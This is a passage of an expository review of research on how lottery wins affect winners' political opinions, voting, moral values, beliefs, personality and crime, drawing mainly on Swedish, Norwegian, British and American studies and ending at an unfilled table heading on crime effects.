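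The lottery studies support the same conclusion with a stronger design. Norwegian and Ethiopian winners did not give less than people who did not win, as they should have if wealth made people selfish. These studies cannot rule out that growing up rich, or spending decades among other rich people, makes people less generous, since a lottery winner has done neither. They also measure donations, whereas most of the studies by Piff and colleagues were about cheating and breaking rules. Researchers could cheaply test honesty by misdelivering letters to lottery winners and matched controls. If Andreoni and colleagues are right, winners who had been poor should return more of the letters that contain cash than similar people who are still poor.

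## Political views and voting after a win

People can share money by giving to charity or by supporting taxes that pay for other people's schools and hospitals. A winner who gives more to charity may still vote for lower taxes, so political views need separate evidence.

In the standard economic model, voters favor whatever policies leave them best off, so a person who suddenly becomes rich should start to prefer policies that suit the rich. Many political scientists instead expect opinions to stay the same, because they think people form a political outlook in adolescence that is hard to change later. On this view, a 50-year-old winner should go on voting as she always has. An economic argument also supports this second hypothesis. A single vote almost never decides an election, so a newly rich voter loses almost nothing by staying loyal to a party that would tax her. The economist Bryan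 Caplan has written that "the price of ideological loyalty is close to zero".

Values could be stable under either hypothesis, since a winner can form a new opinion while holding the same values as before. A shift in opinion would be hard to reconcile with stable values if it concerned matters that don't affect the winner's finances, or if it lasted after the money was gone.

### Which taxes a winner should oppose

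Powdthavee and Oswald (2014), in *Does Money Make People Right-Wing and Inegalitarian?*, express the self-interest hypothesis as a formula. A voter with income y chooses between governments that offer different amounts of public services, P, and pay for them with an income tax at rate t. Her satisfaction is

V = g·v(P) + (1 − g)·u(y(1 − t)).

The functions v and u measure the satisfaction she gets from public services and private spending, and each extra unit adds less than the one before. The weight g is how much she cares about public services compared with her own spending, so it is the closest thing in the formula to a political value. The self-interest hypothesis is that a change in y can move a person to the right or left while g stays the same.

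In this model, a voter who becomes richer does not necessarily want lower taxes. Raising the tax rate takes more money from her than it would if she were poorer, but each pound matters less to her. If her satisfaction rises with the logarithm of her spending, the two effects cancel exactly. For example, if she earns £30,000 and pays 30% in tax, raising the rate by one point costs her £300, or 1.4% of the £21,000 she has left. If she earns £60,000, it costs her £600, which is still 1.4% of what she has left. She would want lower taxes as she grew richer only if the value of extra money fell more slowly than it does in the logarithmic case.

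A lottery prize further weakens the case against income tax, because the prize is usually tax-free. If the woman on £30,000 wins enough to spend another £6,000 a year, the extra point of tax still costs her £300, which is now only 1.1% of her spending. If her values haven't changed, she should mind the tax slightly less than before. A tax on savings, houses or inheritances, however, would take part of the prize. If winners follow their self-interest, they should therefore turn against taxes on wealth, but they have little reason to turn against taxes on wages.

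### American winners

In *Personal Income and Attitudes Toward Redistribution*, Doherty, Gerber and Green (2006) interviewed 342 people who had won a lottery in an eastern American state between 1983 and 2000, and also surveyed the general public. Winners of larger prizes were more hostile to estate taxes and marginally more hostile to government redistribution, but prize size had little effect on their broader views about economic inequality or whether the government should provide social insurance.

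Caplan quotes some of the study's details in *How Does Winning the Lottery Affect Ideology?* on Bet On It. Of four general questions about inequality, only one came close to statistical significance, and three pointed in a direction the researchers had not expected. The result for estate taxes was significant and fits what self-interest predicts, although the loss would fall on the winner's heirs after her death. A winner who opposes the tax may be protecting her children or defending a principle about property.

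The evidence for "little effect" on broad views is weaker. If the researchers had split the 342 winners in half by prize size, the difference between the two averages would have had a standard error of about 0.11 standard deviations (SD), and they would have missed a real difference of 0.2 SD about half the time. They also had no record of winners' opinions before the draw, and winners who agree to an interview may differ from those who refuse.

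In a study published in 2016, the political scientist Erik Peterson looked up about 1,900 American lottery winners in voter files, the official lists of registered voters, rather than interviewing them. According to HuffPost, winners were more likely to become registered Republicans. Brännlund and colleagues report that he found this effect only among people who had not previously registered with a party.

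This result suggests that each hypothesis holds for some people. A committed Democrat may keep her party however much she wins, while someone without a party has no loyalty to overcome. But voters have little reason to update their registration every time their opinions change, so a lifelong Democrat who now votes Republican could still be registered as a Democrat. The difference between the two groups may therefore reflect how often people update their registration as well as how often they change their minds.

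### British winners

British interviewers asked people every year which party they felt closest to and how strongly they supported it. Powdthavee and Oswald combined the answers into a scale from 1 (very strong Labour) to 7 (very strong Conservative) and compared the same winners' positions in years when they had won different amounts. After a win of £500 or more, people were 0.135 points further toward the Conservatives than after a win of less than £100. The researchers note that this is just under half the effect of completing A-levels, the exams British students take at about 18.

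The raw figures also show a shift toward the Conservatives. Among people who had not supported the party the year before, nearly 18% of those who won more than £500 switched to it, compared with 13% of those with no win. The shift appeared only among men. Powdthavee and Oswald suggest that this may be because men won about £150 more on average, or because women rely more on public services. The difference between men and women may also be due to chance, since the two estimates are less than two standard errors apart.

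Their claim that winners become less egalitarian has weaker support. It rests on a question about whether ordinary people get a fair share of the nation's wealth. People with larger wins agreed slightly more, but the result for the whole sample was significant only at the 10% level. The analysis also compared different people with each other as well as the same people over time, so the result could reflect differences between heavy and light gamblers. Among people who did not support the Conservatives, the size of a win made almost no difference to their answers. If money made people less egalitarian, it should have changed this group's answers too.

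### Twenty-one proposals in Sweden

The Swedish survey of 2016 gives the most detailed evidence. Respondents rated 21 policy proposals on a five-point scale, placed themselves on a scale from 0 (left) to 10 (right), and named the rates at which they would tax income from work and from capital. Brännlund and colleagues built five main political measures from the answers. Their other two main measures concern moral values and belief in hard work. Before seeing any answers, they predicted that winners would be most likely to change their minds about taxes on capital. The table gives the effect of each $100,000 won, with positive numbers meaning a move to the right or toward the winner's financial interest.

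| Measure | Effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Opposition to taxes on capital | 0.044 | 0.013 to 0.075 |
| Wanting to tax work more heavily than capital | 0.006 | −0.023 to 0.035 |
| Support for a smaller state and private provision | 0.009 | −0.024 to 0.042 |
| Opposition to redistribution | −0.001 | −0.032 to 0.030 |
| Placing oneself on the right | 0.022 | −0.007 to 0.051 |

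Only the first result is statistically significant, and it reflects opposition to three of the four taxes in the measure. For each $100,000 won, winners became more opposed to bringing back taxes on wealth (by 0.057 SD), inheritances (0.036 SD) and real estate (0.030 SD). Sweden had abolished all three between 2005 and 2008, but politicians still debated whether to restore them. Winners' opinion of the existing tax on income from capital, such as interest and dividends, hardly changed. The wealth tax result remained significant after a correction for testing all 21 proposals at once (p = 0.006), and it held however the researchers grouped the five possible answers.

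Among players of Kombi, the lottery that raises money for the Social Democrats, opposition to capital taxes rose by 0.099 SD per $100,000 won. This estimate is imprecise (p = 0.047), but it suggests that players who choose a left-wing party's lottery still come to dislike a tax on their winnings.

The null results rule out large changes but not moderate ones. On the left-right scale, the interval allows a shift of up to 0.05 SD per $100,000, or about a quarter of an SD for a winner of $500,000. In another check, the researchers gave extra weight to the 111 people who had answered by telephone, to represent everyone who never returned the postal questionnaire. This raised the left-right estimate from 0.022 to 0.070, but much of the increase depended on a few large winners. Leaving out just the largest one reduced the estimate to 0.052.

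Party support also moved to the right. Each $100,000 won raised support for Sweden's four conventional right-wing parties by 1.5 percentage points (p = 0.048), from an average of 35%. Support for left-wing parties fell by 1.1 points and support for the Sweden Democrats, a radical right party, by 0.4, though either fall could be due to chance. The researchers had not planned this analysis, and the difference between the changes for the right and the left narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). As of April 2026, the economics database IDEAS listed no journal version of the study by Brännlund and colleagues.

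### What each tax would cost a winner

Brännlund and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much each tax would cost winners. A lump-sum prize of $100,000 raised a winner's registered wealth by only about $53,500, because winners spent some of the money and put some into things the register does not cover. A restored wealth tax would cost at most $803 a year, or 1.5% of that $53,500.

Income taxes affect a winner much less. In the year after the win, a winner's income from capital rose by $1,144 and income from work fell by $1,216. At a tax rate of about 30% on each, the winner would pay $343 more on capital and $365 less on work, so the total bill would barely change. Self-interest gives a winner some reason to prefer a lower rate on capital and a higher rate on work, but the amounts are small. Winners' preferred rates did not change detectably in the survey.

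The $803 is a maximum because the old tax applied only to wealth above 1.5 million kronor, or roughly $218,000. A winner whose only wealth was $100,000 would have owed nothing, and only someone already at the threshold would have paid the full amount. Many winners of modest prizes therefore had little to lose from the tax unless they owned a valuable house or expected to become richer. Self-interest could still explain the estimate, because the largest prizes pushed their winners over the threshold and also influenced the estimate most. But some winners may have opposed the tax for other reasons.

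The researchers mention two such reasons. Employers usually withhold income tax before workers see the money, while the taxes on wealth and property arrived as a more noticeable yearly bill. People also hate to lose what they already have, so a tax on a prize in the bank may feel like confiscation, while a tax on next year's interest may not. In both cases the winner has acquired something to lose, and her idea of fairness may not have changed.

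Support for a six-hour working day is an exception to winners' general drift to the right. It rose by 0.023 SD per $100,000 won, although people on the right usually oppose the policy. The increase could easily be chance, but it fits with winners taking more time off work. People who have cut their own hours may like the idea of everyone doing so, or may have found that they enjoy working less.

### Opinions that fade as the money goes

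If winners oppose taxes on wealth because they have wealth, their opposition should weaken as they spend it. Brännlund and colleagues tested this by fitting a line through the effects for people who had won in different years. They estimated that a person who had just won $100,000 would be 0.108 SD more opposed to taxes on capital, and that the effect shrinks with each year since the win. Chance alone would produce a trend at least as strong about one time in eleven (p = 0.088), so the evidence that the effect fades is suggestive at best.

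The researchers also estimated the effect of the money winners probably still had. Swedish wealth records suggest that the taxable part of a prize disappears after about 20 years, so they assumed that it shrinks by a twentieth of its original size each year. The estimated effect was 0.113 SD for each $100,000 of remaining wealth, very close to the 0.108 predicted for new winners. If the effect fades with the money, a $100,000 winner's opposition would be about 0.08 SD after five years and 0.04 after twelve, and would vanish after twenty.

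These results fit stable values well. Someone who objected to the tax because of the bill has no reason to object after spending the prize, but someone whose sense of justice had changed should still object. Resentment at having paid the tax would also produce the opposite pattern. Sweden abolished its wealth tax soon after 2006, so people who won in the 1990s may have paid it for years, yet they seem to mind it less than people who won later and paid it briefly or never.

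The survey has no answers from the first five years after a win, so the figure for new winners is an extrapolation, and early winners may have differed from late ones to begin with. The trend also doesn't show whether winners' views change out of plain self-interest or because their values depend on how much money they have. A man might sincerely come to believe that the state has no right to private fortunes while he has one, and stop believing it when he doesn't. Researchers could begin to separate these explanations by interviewing the same winners every few years and asking for their reasons as well as their opinions.

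### A shift too small to detect

Political opinions tend to be correlated. A person who turns against a wealth tax might, to stay consistent, gradually become more skeptical of foreign aid or public ownership. Each change could be too small to detect alone, but together they could form a pattern across the questionnaire.

Brännlund and colleagues looked for such a pattern after seeing the data. They used people who had won less than $20,000 to measure the association between opinions on the tax on fortunes and opinions on each of the other 20 proposals. They then multiplied each association by the lottery's effect on support for the tax, −0.057 SD. For example, if people who are one SD more favorable to the tax are typically 0.2 SD more favorable to reducing inequality, a winner's support for reducing inequality should fall by 0.2 × 0.057, or about 0.011 SD. Most of the predicted changes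 were about this size, and the survey was too small to detect them individually.

The predictions correlated with the actual estimates (0.64, p = 0.003). When the researchers left out the other questions on capital taxes, the correlation fell to 0.37 and was no longer significant (p = 0.147). The size of the state was another exception. Winners were expected to want a smaller state but leaned slightly toward a bigger one, perhaps because they had more time for parks and theaters.

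This is weaker evidence of a broad shift than the first correlation suggests, because the same people answered every question. If the large winners happened to be slightly more right-wing than their controls before the draw, their answers would lean to the right on almost every proposal, and furthest on those most closely linked to the tax on fortunes, even if the money had changed none of their other opinions. The test is therefore consistent with a small shift of opinion to the right, but doesn't show that there was one.

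A broad shift in political views would be stronger evidence against stable values than the change on taxes, because winning money gives a person no obvious reason to change her mind about refugees or the environment. But the estimated changes on those subjects were very close to zero. Per $100,000 won, support for accepting fewer refugees moved by 0.006 SD and the index of environmental opinions by 0.004 SD.

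### Winners and people with higher incomes

Richer Swedes are more right-wing than poorer ones on every political measure in the survey. To see how much of this comes from money, Brännlund and colleagues compared the effect of an extra $10,000 a year from a prize, spread over 20 years, with the difference associated with each extra $10,000 of income, much as in the comparison for wellbeing. The last column gives the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed if the two were really equal.

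| Measure | Prize (SD) | Income gradient (SD) | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opposition to taxes on capital | 0.073 | 0.035 | 0.169 |
| Wanting to tax work more heavily than capital | 0.010 | 0.042 | 0.213 |
| Support for a smaller state and private provision | 0.016 | 0.038 | 0.457 |
| Opposition to redistribution | −0.002 | 0.062 | 0.021 |
| Placing oneself on the right | 0.037 | 0.056 | 0.458 |

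Winning a prize changed opinions on capital taxes at least as much as the difference in opinion between rich and poor would predict, so self-interest could explain that whole difference. The clearest contrast is redistribution. People with high incomes oppose it more than people with low incomes, but winning money did not detectably increase opposition to it. High earners' opposition may come from their upbringing, education or job, or from a belief that they earned what they have. For the other three measures, the margins of error are too wide to tell whether money explains all, some or none of the difference.

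When Brännlund and colleagues compared Swedish twins with each other, the differences in opinion between richer and poorer people shrank considerably, so part of those differences must come from genes or a shared childhood. But on several measures, including taxes on capital, the richer of two identical twins was still more right-wing. The researchers take this as a sign that political preferences can change in adulthood. This evidence is weaker than that from lottery studies, because one twin may have become richer for reasons that also shaped their politics.

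### Why the British estimates are so much larger

Brännlund and colleagues find that their estimates are similar in size to those of Peterson and of Doherty and colleagues, but far smaller than those of Powdthavee and Oswald. The British shift of 0.135 points on the seven-point scale is about 0.09 SD. If the typical win above £500 was as large as £5,000, or about $8,000, the shift at the Swedish rate for the left-right scale would be less than 0.002 SD, about 50 times smaller than the British estimate.

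Timing could explain part of the gap, since the British interviews took place within about a year of the win and the Swedish survey at least five years after it. But it can't explain a factor of 50, because even the Swedish figure for new winners, on the subject where winners' views shifted most, is only 0.108 SD for $100,000.

Self-interest also seems unlikely to explain the British result. Spread over 20 years, a £500 prize is worth about £30 a year, which is too little to change which party's taxes would suit the winner. Such a small win could still lead someone to change parties for reasons other than money, such as a good mood or a feeling of being a winner in life.

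Powdthavee and Oswald's result also depends on how they measured prizes. They used the logarithm of the prize, which treats the step from £1 to £10 as equal to the step from £1,000 to £10,000. Since about 94% of the wins in their sample were below £500, differences among trivial prizes could influence the result. When they used the prize in plain pounds, the estimate was no longer statistically significant. It was also implausibly large, implying that each £1,000 made people about 0.6 percentage points more likely to favor the Conservatives over Labour, or roughly 36 points for $100,000, compared with 1.5 points in Sweden.

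The most likely cause is the missing information on ticket purchases, which also weakens the British work on personality. Comparing people with themselves over time removes the effect of a constant taste for gambling, but people do not buy the same number of tickets every year. Someone who gets a better job may spend more on the lottery, win more as a result, and become more Conservative because of the job. The researchers adjusted for household income and occupation, but the records don't cover everything that changes in a person's life. Age and education also predicted how much people won the following year, which should not happen if winnings were pure luck. The researchers attribute such patterns to how keenly people play.

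They ran two checks to address this kind of doubt. In the first, supporting the Conservatives in one year did not predict a larger win in the next, which makes it less likely that Conservatives gamble more, though a third factor could still change both party support and gambling at once. In the second, they looked at people who had won exactly £1, reasoning that such a win should have no effect unless it reflected a gambling habit. They found no significant effect, but the standard error was more than 5 percentage points, so the check could have missed a difference of 10 points.

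The British study is probably right about the direction of the change, since winners in Sweden and the United States also moved to the right on some measures. But the shift it reports is too large to be credible as an effect of the money. The Swedish results also don't support the claim that winners stop caring about equality, since the prizes there were much larger and views on redistribution did not change.

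### Voting and standing for office in Sweden

Voting takes more effort than stating an opinion about taxes, and standing for office takes much more still. Richer people are more likely to vote and to stand for office. In Sweden, turnout in national elections rises from about 65% among people with the lowest incomes to 95% among those with the highest, and in elections to the European Parliament from about 25% to 80%.

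Winning the lottery had no clear effect on voter turnout. Brännlund and colleagues matched players to digitized electoral rolls, which record who voted, rather than relying on self-reports. Each $100,000 won raised turnout in national elections by an estimated 0.1 percentage points, with a confidence interval from about −0.4 to 0.6. In European elections, turnout fell by 0.6 points, which may be chance. The researchers could rule out effects a quarter as large as the association between income and turnout in national elections, and a tenth as large in European ones.

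The belief that one ought to vote is a value, and these figures give some indirect evidence about whether winning changes it. Swedish elections take place on Sundays, nobody has to register, and voting usually takes a few minutes. Money therefore removes few obstacles, so a change in turnout would more probably reflect a change in how much people cared. European elections are the better test because only about half of the players voted in them, and those who were close to not voting could easily have stopped. The results rule out a fall in turnout of more than about 1.5 percentage points per $100,000 won, so winning did not make many people lose interest in voting.

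Winners were also no more likely to become candidates. About 2.1% of players stood for parliament, a county council or a municipal assembly after the draw, and each $100,000 won lowered the chance by 0.06 percentage points, well within the margin of error. People with the highest incomes are almost six times as likely to stand as people with the lowest. Winners work fewer hours after the win, but they don't seem to spend the extra time on politics. However, parties choose the candidates, so a winner who wanted to stand might have failed to get a nomination.

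The researchers also followed people who were under 18 when a parent won. They spent the rest of their childhood in a richer home, at the age when political habits are supposed to form. As adults, they were no more likely to vote or stand for office than the children of other players. The estimates are less precise than those for the winners, but they rule out an effect on turnout half as large as the gap between the children of richer and poorer Swedes. Most of that gap therefore comes from something other than parents' money.

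### The Norwegian rise in turnout

Geys and Sørensen found that recent lottery wins slightly increased voter turnout in Norway. They used official voting records for the local elections of 2015 and 2019 and the national elections of 2017 and 2021. People who had won more than 100,000 kroner (about $10,000) in the two years before an election were 1.6 to 1.9 percentage points more likely to vote. Wins from earlier years had no detectable effect.

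The study's median prize of 250,000 kroner would move a person three to four steps up a ten-step income ladder. Norwegians that far apart in income differ in turnout by 9.2 to 13.4 percentage points, but winning raised turnout by only about an eighth to a fifth of that. Geys and Sørensen also found that turnout rose by 0.6 to 4.1 points among people whose ordinary earnings had risen four steps, depending on their starting income. The results from both countries therefore support the conclusion that most of the link between income and voting comes from something other than money.

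Timing is the simplest explanation for the remaining difference. The Swedish researchers had individual voting records for only a few elections, and they used the first one available after each win. For a player who won in 1997, that was the 2010 election. If a win raises turnout for only two years, as in Norway, a study with gaps this long would hardly detect the effect.

High turnout in Sweden is a less convincing explanation. Over 90% of the players voted in national elections, which left little room for an increase, but turnout didn't rise in European elections either, where there was plenty of room. The two teams also measured different things. The Swedish estimate is an average effect per $100,000 won, while the Norwegian one compares people who had a large win with people who didn't. If any sizeable prize raises turnout by the same small amount, the Swedish estimate will understate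 the effect, because it assumes that ten times the money has ten times the effect.

The Norwegian comparison may also exaggerate the effect. Geys and Sørensen did not know who had bought tickets, so they treated people who had won between 1993 and 2006 as current players. Some of those people will since have stopped playing because of illness or old age, which also makes it harder to vote, whereas someone who won last year was well enough to buy a ticket last year. The rise in turnout came largely from people aged 66 and over (2.0 to 4.7 points), the group in which this bias would be strongest. Comparing each person with themselves in other elections gave similar results but doesn't solve the problem, because health declines over time.

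Geys and Sørensen prefer another explanation, that extra money helps some older people keep voting when they would otherwise have stopped. A winner who can now afford a taxi to the polling station may vote for the same reason she always did. The Swedish data could help decide between the two explanations. Hundreds of thousands of the Swedish players had savings accounts that paid out prizes between 1986 and 2003, and the researchers using these data have the electoral rolls for September 1994. They could compare people who won in the two years before that election with other account holders from the same draws, since any difference in health between the two groups should be due to chance.

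## Moral values, beliefs, personality and crime after a win

A winner may oppose a tax because it now costs her money, and an older winner may vote because he can now afford a taxi, without either one's values having changed. Such practical reasons are less likely to explain changes in answers to questions about right and wrong. The 2016 Swedish survey included seven such questions, and the answers are more direct evidence of whether values stay stable than anything winners did with their money. The researchers chose these questions to test one idea about how wealth might corrupt people.

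### How spending could soften moral views

Östling (2009), in *Economic Influences on Moral Values*, argues that if people buy more of a morally doubtful good as they get richer, their doubts about it should shrink. He starts from cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their behavior conflicts with their beliefs, which they can relieve by deciding that the behavior isn't so wrong after all. One of his examples is air travel, which pollutes and which people can afford more of as their incomes rise. Another is the Catholic Church, which lifted its ban on eating meat on Fridays in the mid-1960s, supposedly because people had become richer and meat cheaper.

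In the model, a person decides how much of each good to buy and, at the same time, how wrong to consider it. With one doubtful good, she tries to make this expression as large as possible:

u − d(m, x) − κ(μ − m)².

Here u is the satisfaction she gets from everything she buys, and x is the amount of the doubtful good she buys. μ is how wrong she originally thinks the good is, and m is how wrong she allows herself to think it is. The function d is her discomfort, which grows with both m and x. The last term is the penalty for deceiving herself, which grows as m moves away from μ, and κ is how hard she finds self-deception.

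Her best choice is a compromise between discomfort and self-deception. If the discomfort takes a simple form such as m²x, the best m is μ/(1 + x/κ). For example, suppose a woman originally rates the wrongness of flying at 10, and κ is also 10. She would rate it at 8.3 if she flew twice a year, and at 6.7 if she won the lottery and started flying five times a year.

The model predicts that people will judge a behaviour more harshly if they do it less often as they get richer. Östling thinks it can also explain attitudes to benefit fraud. Someone who stops cheating on benefits because she no longer needs the money has less of her own behaviour to excuse, so she should judge the practice more harshly.

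Östling leaves open whether the softening lasts. One possibility is that people deceive themselves only while they keep buying, in which case the woman's rating returns to 8.3 when the money runs out and she goes back to two flights a year. The other is a lasting change in values, in which each year's rating becomes the starting point for the next. After three years of five flights a year, her rating would be 3.0, compared with 5.8 for a neighbor who began with the same view and kept flying twice a year. Östling expects clear, well-defined principles to resist this change better than vague ones.

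Money might also make people behave more morally. Östling mentions the economist Andrei Shleifer's argument that richer people can better afford to do the right thing when it is expensive. In *Values as Luxury Goods and Political Behavior*, Enke, Polborn and Wu similarly theorize that voters give more weight to their values, relative to their material interests, as their income rises. The theory implies that rich Americans with liberal moral views vote against their economic interests considerably more often than poor Americans with conservative moral views, and two data sets support this.

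On this theory, a lottery winner could keep the same values and act on them more. The Swedish tax results don't fit the theory especially well, since winners turned against the taxes that would cost them most. But a large prize also gives people more to lose from those taxes, so the two effects are hard to separate.

### Seven questions about right and wrong

Östling tested his prediction with data from the World Values Survey, an international questionnaire, and found a pattern with income that fits the model. He describes the result as not entirely conclusive because of limitations in the data. A lottery offers a better test, and he later helped carry out that test.

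Brännlund and colleagues adapted seven questions from the World Values Survey about whether certain behaviors are morally defensible. They combined the answers into an index, with higher scores for more self-serving answers. Each $100,000 won raised the index by an estimated 0.005 standard deviations (standard error 0.015). If money had no effect, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 73% of the time.

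The 95% confidence interval runs from −0.024 to 0.034 SD per $100,000 won, or from about −0.04 to 0.05 SD for a winner of $145,000. This rules out a large softening or hardening of moral views among people who win ordinary large prizes.

These results can't rule out a small change. The upper limit of 0.034 SD per $100,000 is almost as large as the 0.037 SD rise in life satisfaction that Lindqvist and colleagues found in the same survey. If winners' morals had softened by 0.03 SD per $100,000, the survey would have had only about an even chance of detecting it.

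The interval allows for larger effects at larger prizes. If the effect grew in proportion to the prize, the limits for a $1 million win would be about −0.24 and 0.34 SD. At the upper limit, the typical winner would be more permissive than 63% of comparable people instead of 50%, a difference friends might notice. At the lower limit, the typical winner would be stricter than about 60% of them.

The assumption that the effect grows in proportion to the win could be wrong in either direction. The tenth $100,000 probably changes a person's life less than the first, which would make the limits for a millionaire narrower. But if money corrupts only when people have enough to escape the consequences of their actions, the effect might be almost zero up to $1 million and large above it. The survey had only eight respondents above that amount, too few to detect such a pattern.

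Richer and poorer Swedes also gave similar answers to the moral questions. Among people who had won less than $20,000, an extra $10,000 of yearly income went with a score only 0.013 SD higher on the index, a difference that could be chance. The corresponding difference for opposition to redistribution was 0.062 SD. Lottery evidence on voting and health overturns the impression one would get from comparing rich and poor people, but here both comparisons suggest that income has little to do with people's answers.

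The result is better evidence about winners' morals than about Östling's model, which predicts softer views only of things that winners do more often. Most winners spent their prizes slowly, and the survey did not show whether they had taken up anything they used to disapprove of. The index is also an average, so it could stay the same if winners became more tolerant of an expensive vice and less tolerant of a poor person's fraud, both of which the model predicts.

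In the Swedish data, the effects on most of the main outcomes, including moral values, tended to be weaker for people who had won longer ago. The researchers found this tendency after seeing the data, and the overall effect on moral values is so close to zero that it could not weaken much. Still, moral views might soften for a few years and then recover, as they would in the version of the model without lasting self-deception.

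The telephone interviews with people who had ignored the postal survey left out the moral questions, so the researchers could use them to check how missing answers affected the political results but not the moral ones.

### Luck, trust and fate

The survey also asked about beliefs that might shift along with a person's moral outlook. These are mostly opinions about how the world works rather than values, but a person who came to believe that the rich deserve their wealth, or that other people can't be trusted, might treat others differently.

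Brännlund and colleagues planned in advance to study only one of these beliefs, whether success in life comes from hard work or from luck and connections. They analyzed the others only after seeing the data. The table shows the effect of each $100,000 won on the moral index and on each belief.

| Measure | Effect (SD) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| More self-serving moral views | 0.005 | −0.024 to 0.034 |
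| Success comes from hard work, not luck | −0.028 | −0.063 to 0.007 |
| Trust in other people | −0.008 | −0.039 to 0.023 |
| Money is important for happiness | 0.011 | −0.022 to 0.044 |
| People can succeed without a large group's support | 0.012 | −0.021 to 0.045 |
| Belief in free will | 0.000 | −0.035 to 0.035 |
| Belief in fate | 0.013 | −0.018 to 0.044 |
| Belief that events are unpredictable | −0.016 | −0.045 to 0.013 |

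Lottery winners came to believe slightly less that success comes from hard work, whereas a self-serving shift would have strengthened that belief. The decrease could be chance, but the confidence interval rules out all but a very small increase. Even if the effect grows in proportion to the prize, a $1 million win would strengthen the belief by at most about 0.07 SD. Brännlund and colleagues contrast this with studies of people who received land titles or homes, whose beliefs did shift in a self-serving direction.

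People who earn more believe more strongly in hard work, by 0.042 SD for every extra $10,000 of yearly income. An extra $10,000 a year from a lottery prize weakened that belief by 0.047 SD, and the two estimates differ significantly (p = 0.003). High earners may have learned from their careers that effort leads to success, or they may prefer to think so. Lottery winners have seen luck make someone rich, so it would be reasonable for them to believe slightly more in luck.

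If winners take years to persuade themselves that they deserve their money, as some have suggested, they don't seem to do so by deciding that success follows effort. They may instead come to regard the prize as theirs, as married Swedish winners seem to do when they keep most of it in their own names.

The studies of wellbeing leave open whether winners are more satisfied because they have come to care more about money. When asked, winners were hardly more likely than others to think money important for happiness. This is weak evidence against that explanation, because a person can believe that money matters little for happiness in general and still think about her own bank balance every day.

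Richer people tend to trust others more, and earlier research suggested that income is part of the reason. One of those studies used Russia's 2009 economic crisis, when many people lost income. Swedish lottery winners, however, did not become more trusting. Both findings could be correct, since people who lose a job in a crisis may learn that others will let them down, while lottery winners learn nothing about other people from winning.

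Belief in fate, free will and unpredictability hardly differed between winners and their matched controls, even though someone who picked a ticket from a stack on television and won a fortune might well conclude that it was meant to happen. These measures are rough, because the researchers asked only one question each about fate and unpredictability and three about free will.

### Personality

British researchers got very different results when they looked at personality. Powdthavee and colleagues used the "Big Five", a set of traits that psychologists use to summarize how people differ. The traits are agreeableness (how kind and cooperative someone is), conscientiousness (how careful and hardworking), extraversion (how sociable and assertive), neuroticism (how prone to anxiety or anger), and openness (how curious and imaginative). Some psychologists have argued that these traits "set like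 plaster" in early adulthood. The researchers wanted to know whether money could still change them.

They found that winners of larger prizes were more agreeable, more extraverted and less neurotic. They describe these as the effects of a 1% larger prize, but their equations use the natural logarithm of the prize, so the figures are for a prize about 2.7 times as large. On that reading, winning 2.7 times as much raised agreeableness by 0.11 SD and extraversion by 0.05 SD, and lowered neuroticism by 0.07 SD. If a 1% larger prize had these effects, someone who won £110 would be about one SD more agreeable than someone who won £100.

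Agreeableness is the closest of the five personality traits to a moral value. The statements used to measure it include "I see myself as someone who is considerate and kind to almost everyone". If the finding is right, money makes people nicer, contrary to the belief that money corrupts. The change in neuroticism is easier to explain without a change in character, because people with more money have less to worry about.

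The evidence is weak, however. Most of the 1,053 winners had won less than £100. Only 38 had won £1,000 or more, and the researchers compared them with everyone else in a separate analysis. They appeared to be 0.9 SD more agreeable, 0.6 SD more conscientious, 0.4 SD more extraverted and 0.8 SD less neurotic. A rise of 0.9 SD would take an average person past four-fifths of the population, which is a large change to expect from a prize that might have been only £1,000.

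The survey also measured personality only once, in 2005, so it shows that people with larger wins had different personalities from people with smaller wins, but not that anyone's personality had changed. Powdthavee and colleagues acknowledge this and add that any effect might be temporary.

The researchers looked for signs that personality influenced winnings. People who scored higher for neuroticism in 2005 won less the following year, a statistically significant link. Since personality cannot affect a lottery draw, the most likely explanation, apart from chance, is that calmer people bought more tickets. The link was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for 2005 winnings, which they found reassuring. But 2005 winnings also partly reflect how much people play.

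To deal with this problem, the researchers used the previous year's win as an instrument. They predicted each person's current win from what that person had won the year before, then estimated how personality varied with the predicted win. They argued that people spend some of their winnings on more tickets, so a lucky win in one year leads to a larger one in the next. The method works only if last year's win has no link to personality except through this year's win.

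This is hard to believe, because keen players win more than occasional players every year. Last year's win is therefore also a sign of how much someone plays, which is the difference the method needs to remove. About half of the people who won in one year had also won the year before, as one would expect if many of them were regular players. Also, if a win can change someone's personality, last year's win should have changed it too, even without a win this year. The researchers tested for a separate effect of last year's win and found none, but a study of this size could easily miss one.

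The paper may also have scored agreeableness incorrectly. It describes adding up the scores for three statements, one of which is "I see myself as someone who is sometimes rude to others". For the other traits, it mentions reversing the scores of negative statements, such as the one about laziness for conscientiousness, but it doesn't mention reversing this one. This may only be an omission in the write-up, but if the score wasn't reversed, ruder people would have scored as more agreeable.

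Two other data sets offer a partial check. Powdthavee and colleagues also looked at winners of at least €500 in a German survey, and again larger prizes went with more extraversion and less neuroticism. But there were too few winners for them to use the instrument, so differences in how much people play could explain this result. In Sweden, where the comparison is fair, winners' mental health hardly improved. A fall of 0.8 SD in neuroticism should have shown up in their mental health, unless the fall faded within five years.

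The British result is therefore very weak evidence that winning changes character. A proper test would measure the same people's personalities before and after a win and record how many tickets they held. The German survey repeats its personality questions only every four years and doesn't record lottery prizes in every round.

### Crime among winners

People can condemn dishonesty in a questionnaire and still act dishonestly. Criminal records show what people did, but only when they were caught. They also include people who would not have answered a questionnaire. Swedish records go back to 1975, so researchers can see whether a player had a conviction before the draw.

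Few outcomes vary as much with income as crime does. Over five years, American men in the poorest tenth of the population are 60 times as likely to receive a prison sentence as men in the richest tenth. In Sweden the ratio is 20. In *Does Wealth Inhibit Criminal Behavior?*, Cesarini, Isen and colleagues (2025) linked lottery players in both countries to official records to find out how much of this gap comes from money. They published their plan for the Swedish analysis before combining the lottery and crime data, and added the American analysis later.

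The Swedish part uses all four lottery samples and counts any conviction in the seven years after the draw, including fines that a prosecutor imposes without a trial. The American part covers more than a million people who won between 2011 and 2014, and counts terms in state or federal prison. The researchers don't know which tickets the Americans bought, so they can't assume that winners of $300,000 resemble winners of $5,000. For wins in 2012, for example, they compared how often the two groups went to prison over the next seven years. They then took two groups of the same age who won similar amounts in 2020, and subtracted the difference between those groups over the same years. These people had not yet won, so the difference between them should reflect only what kind of people win large and small prizes.

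The table shows the effects of each $100,000 won, in percentage points, for winners and for their children.

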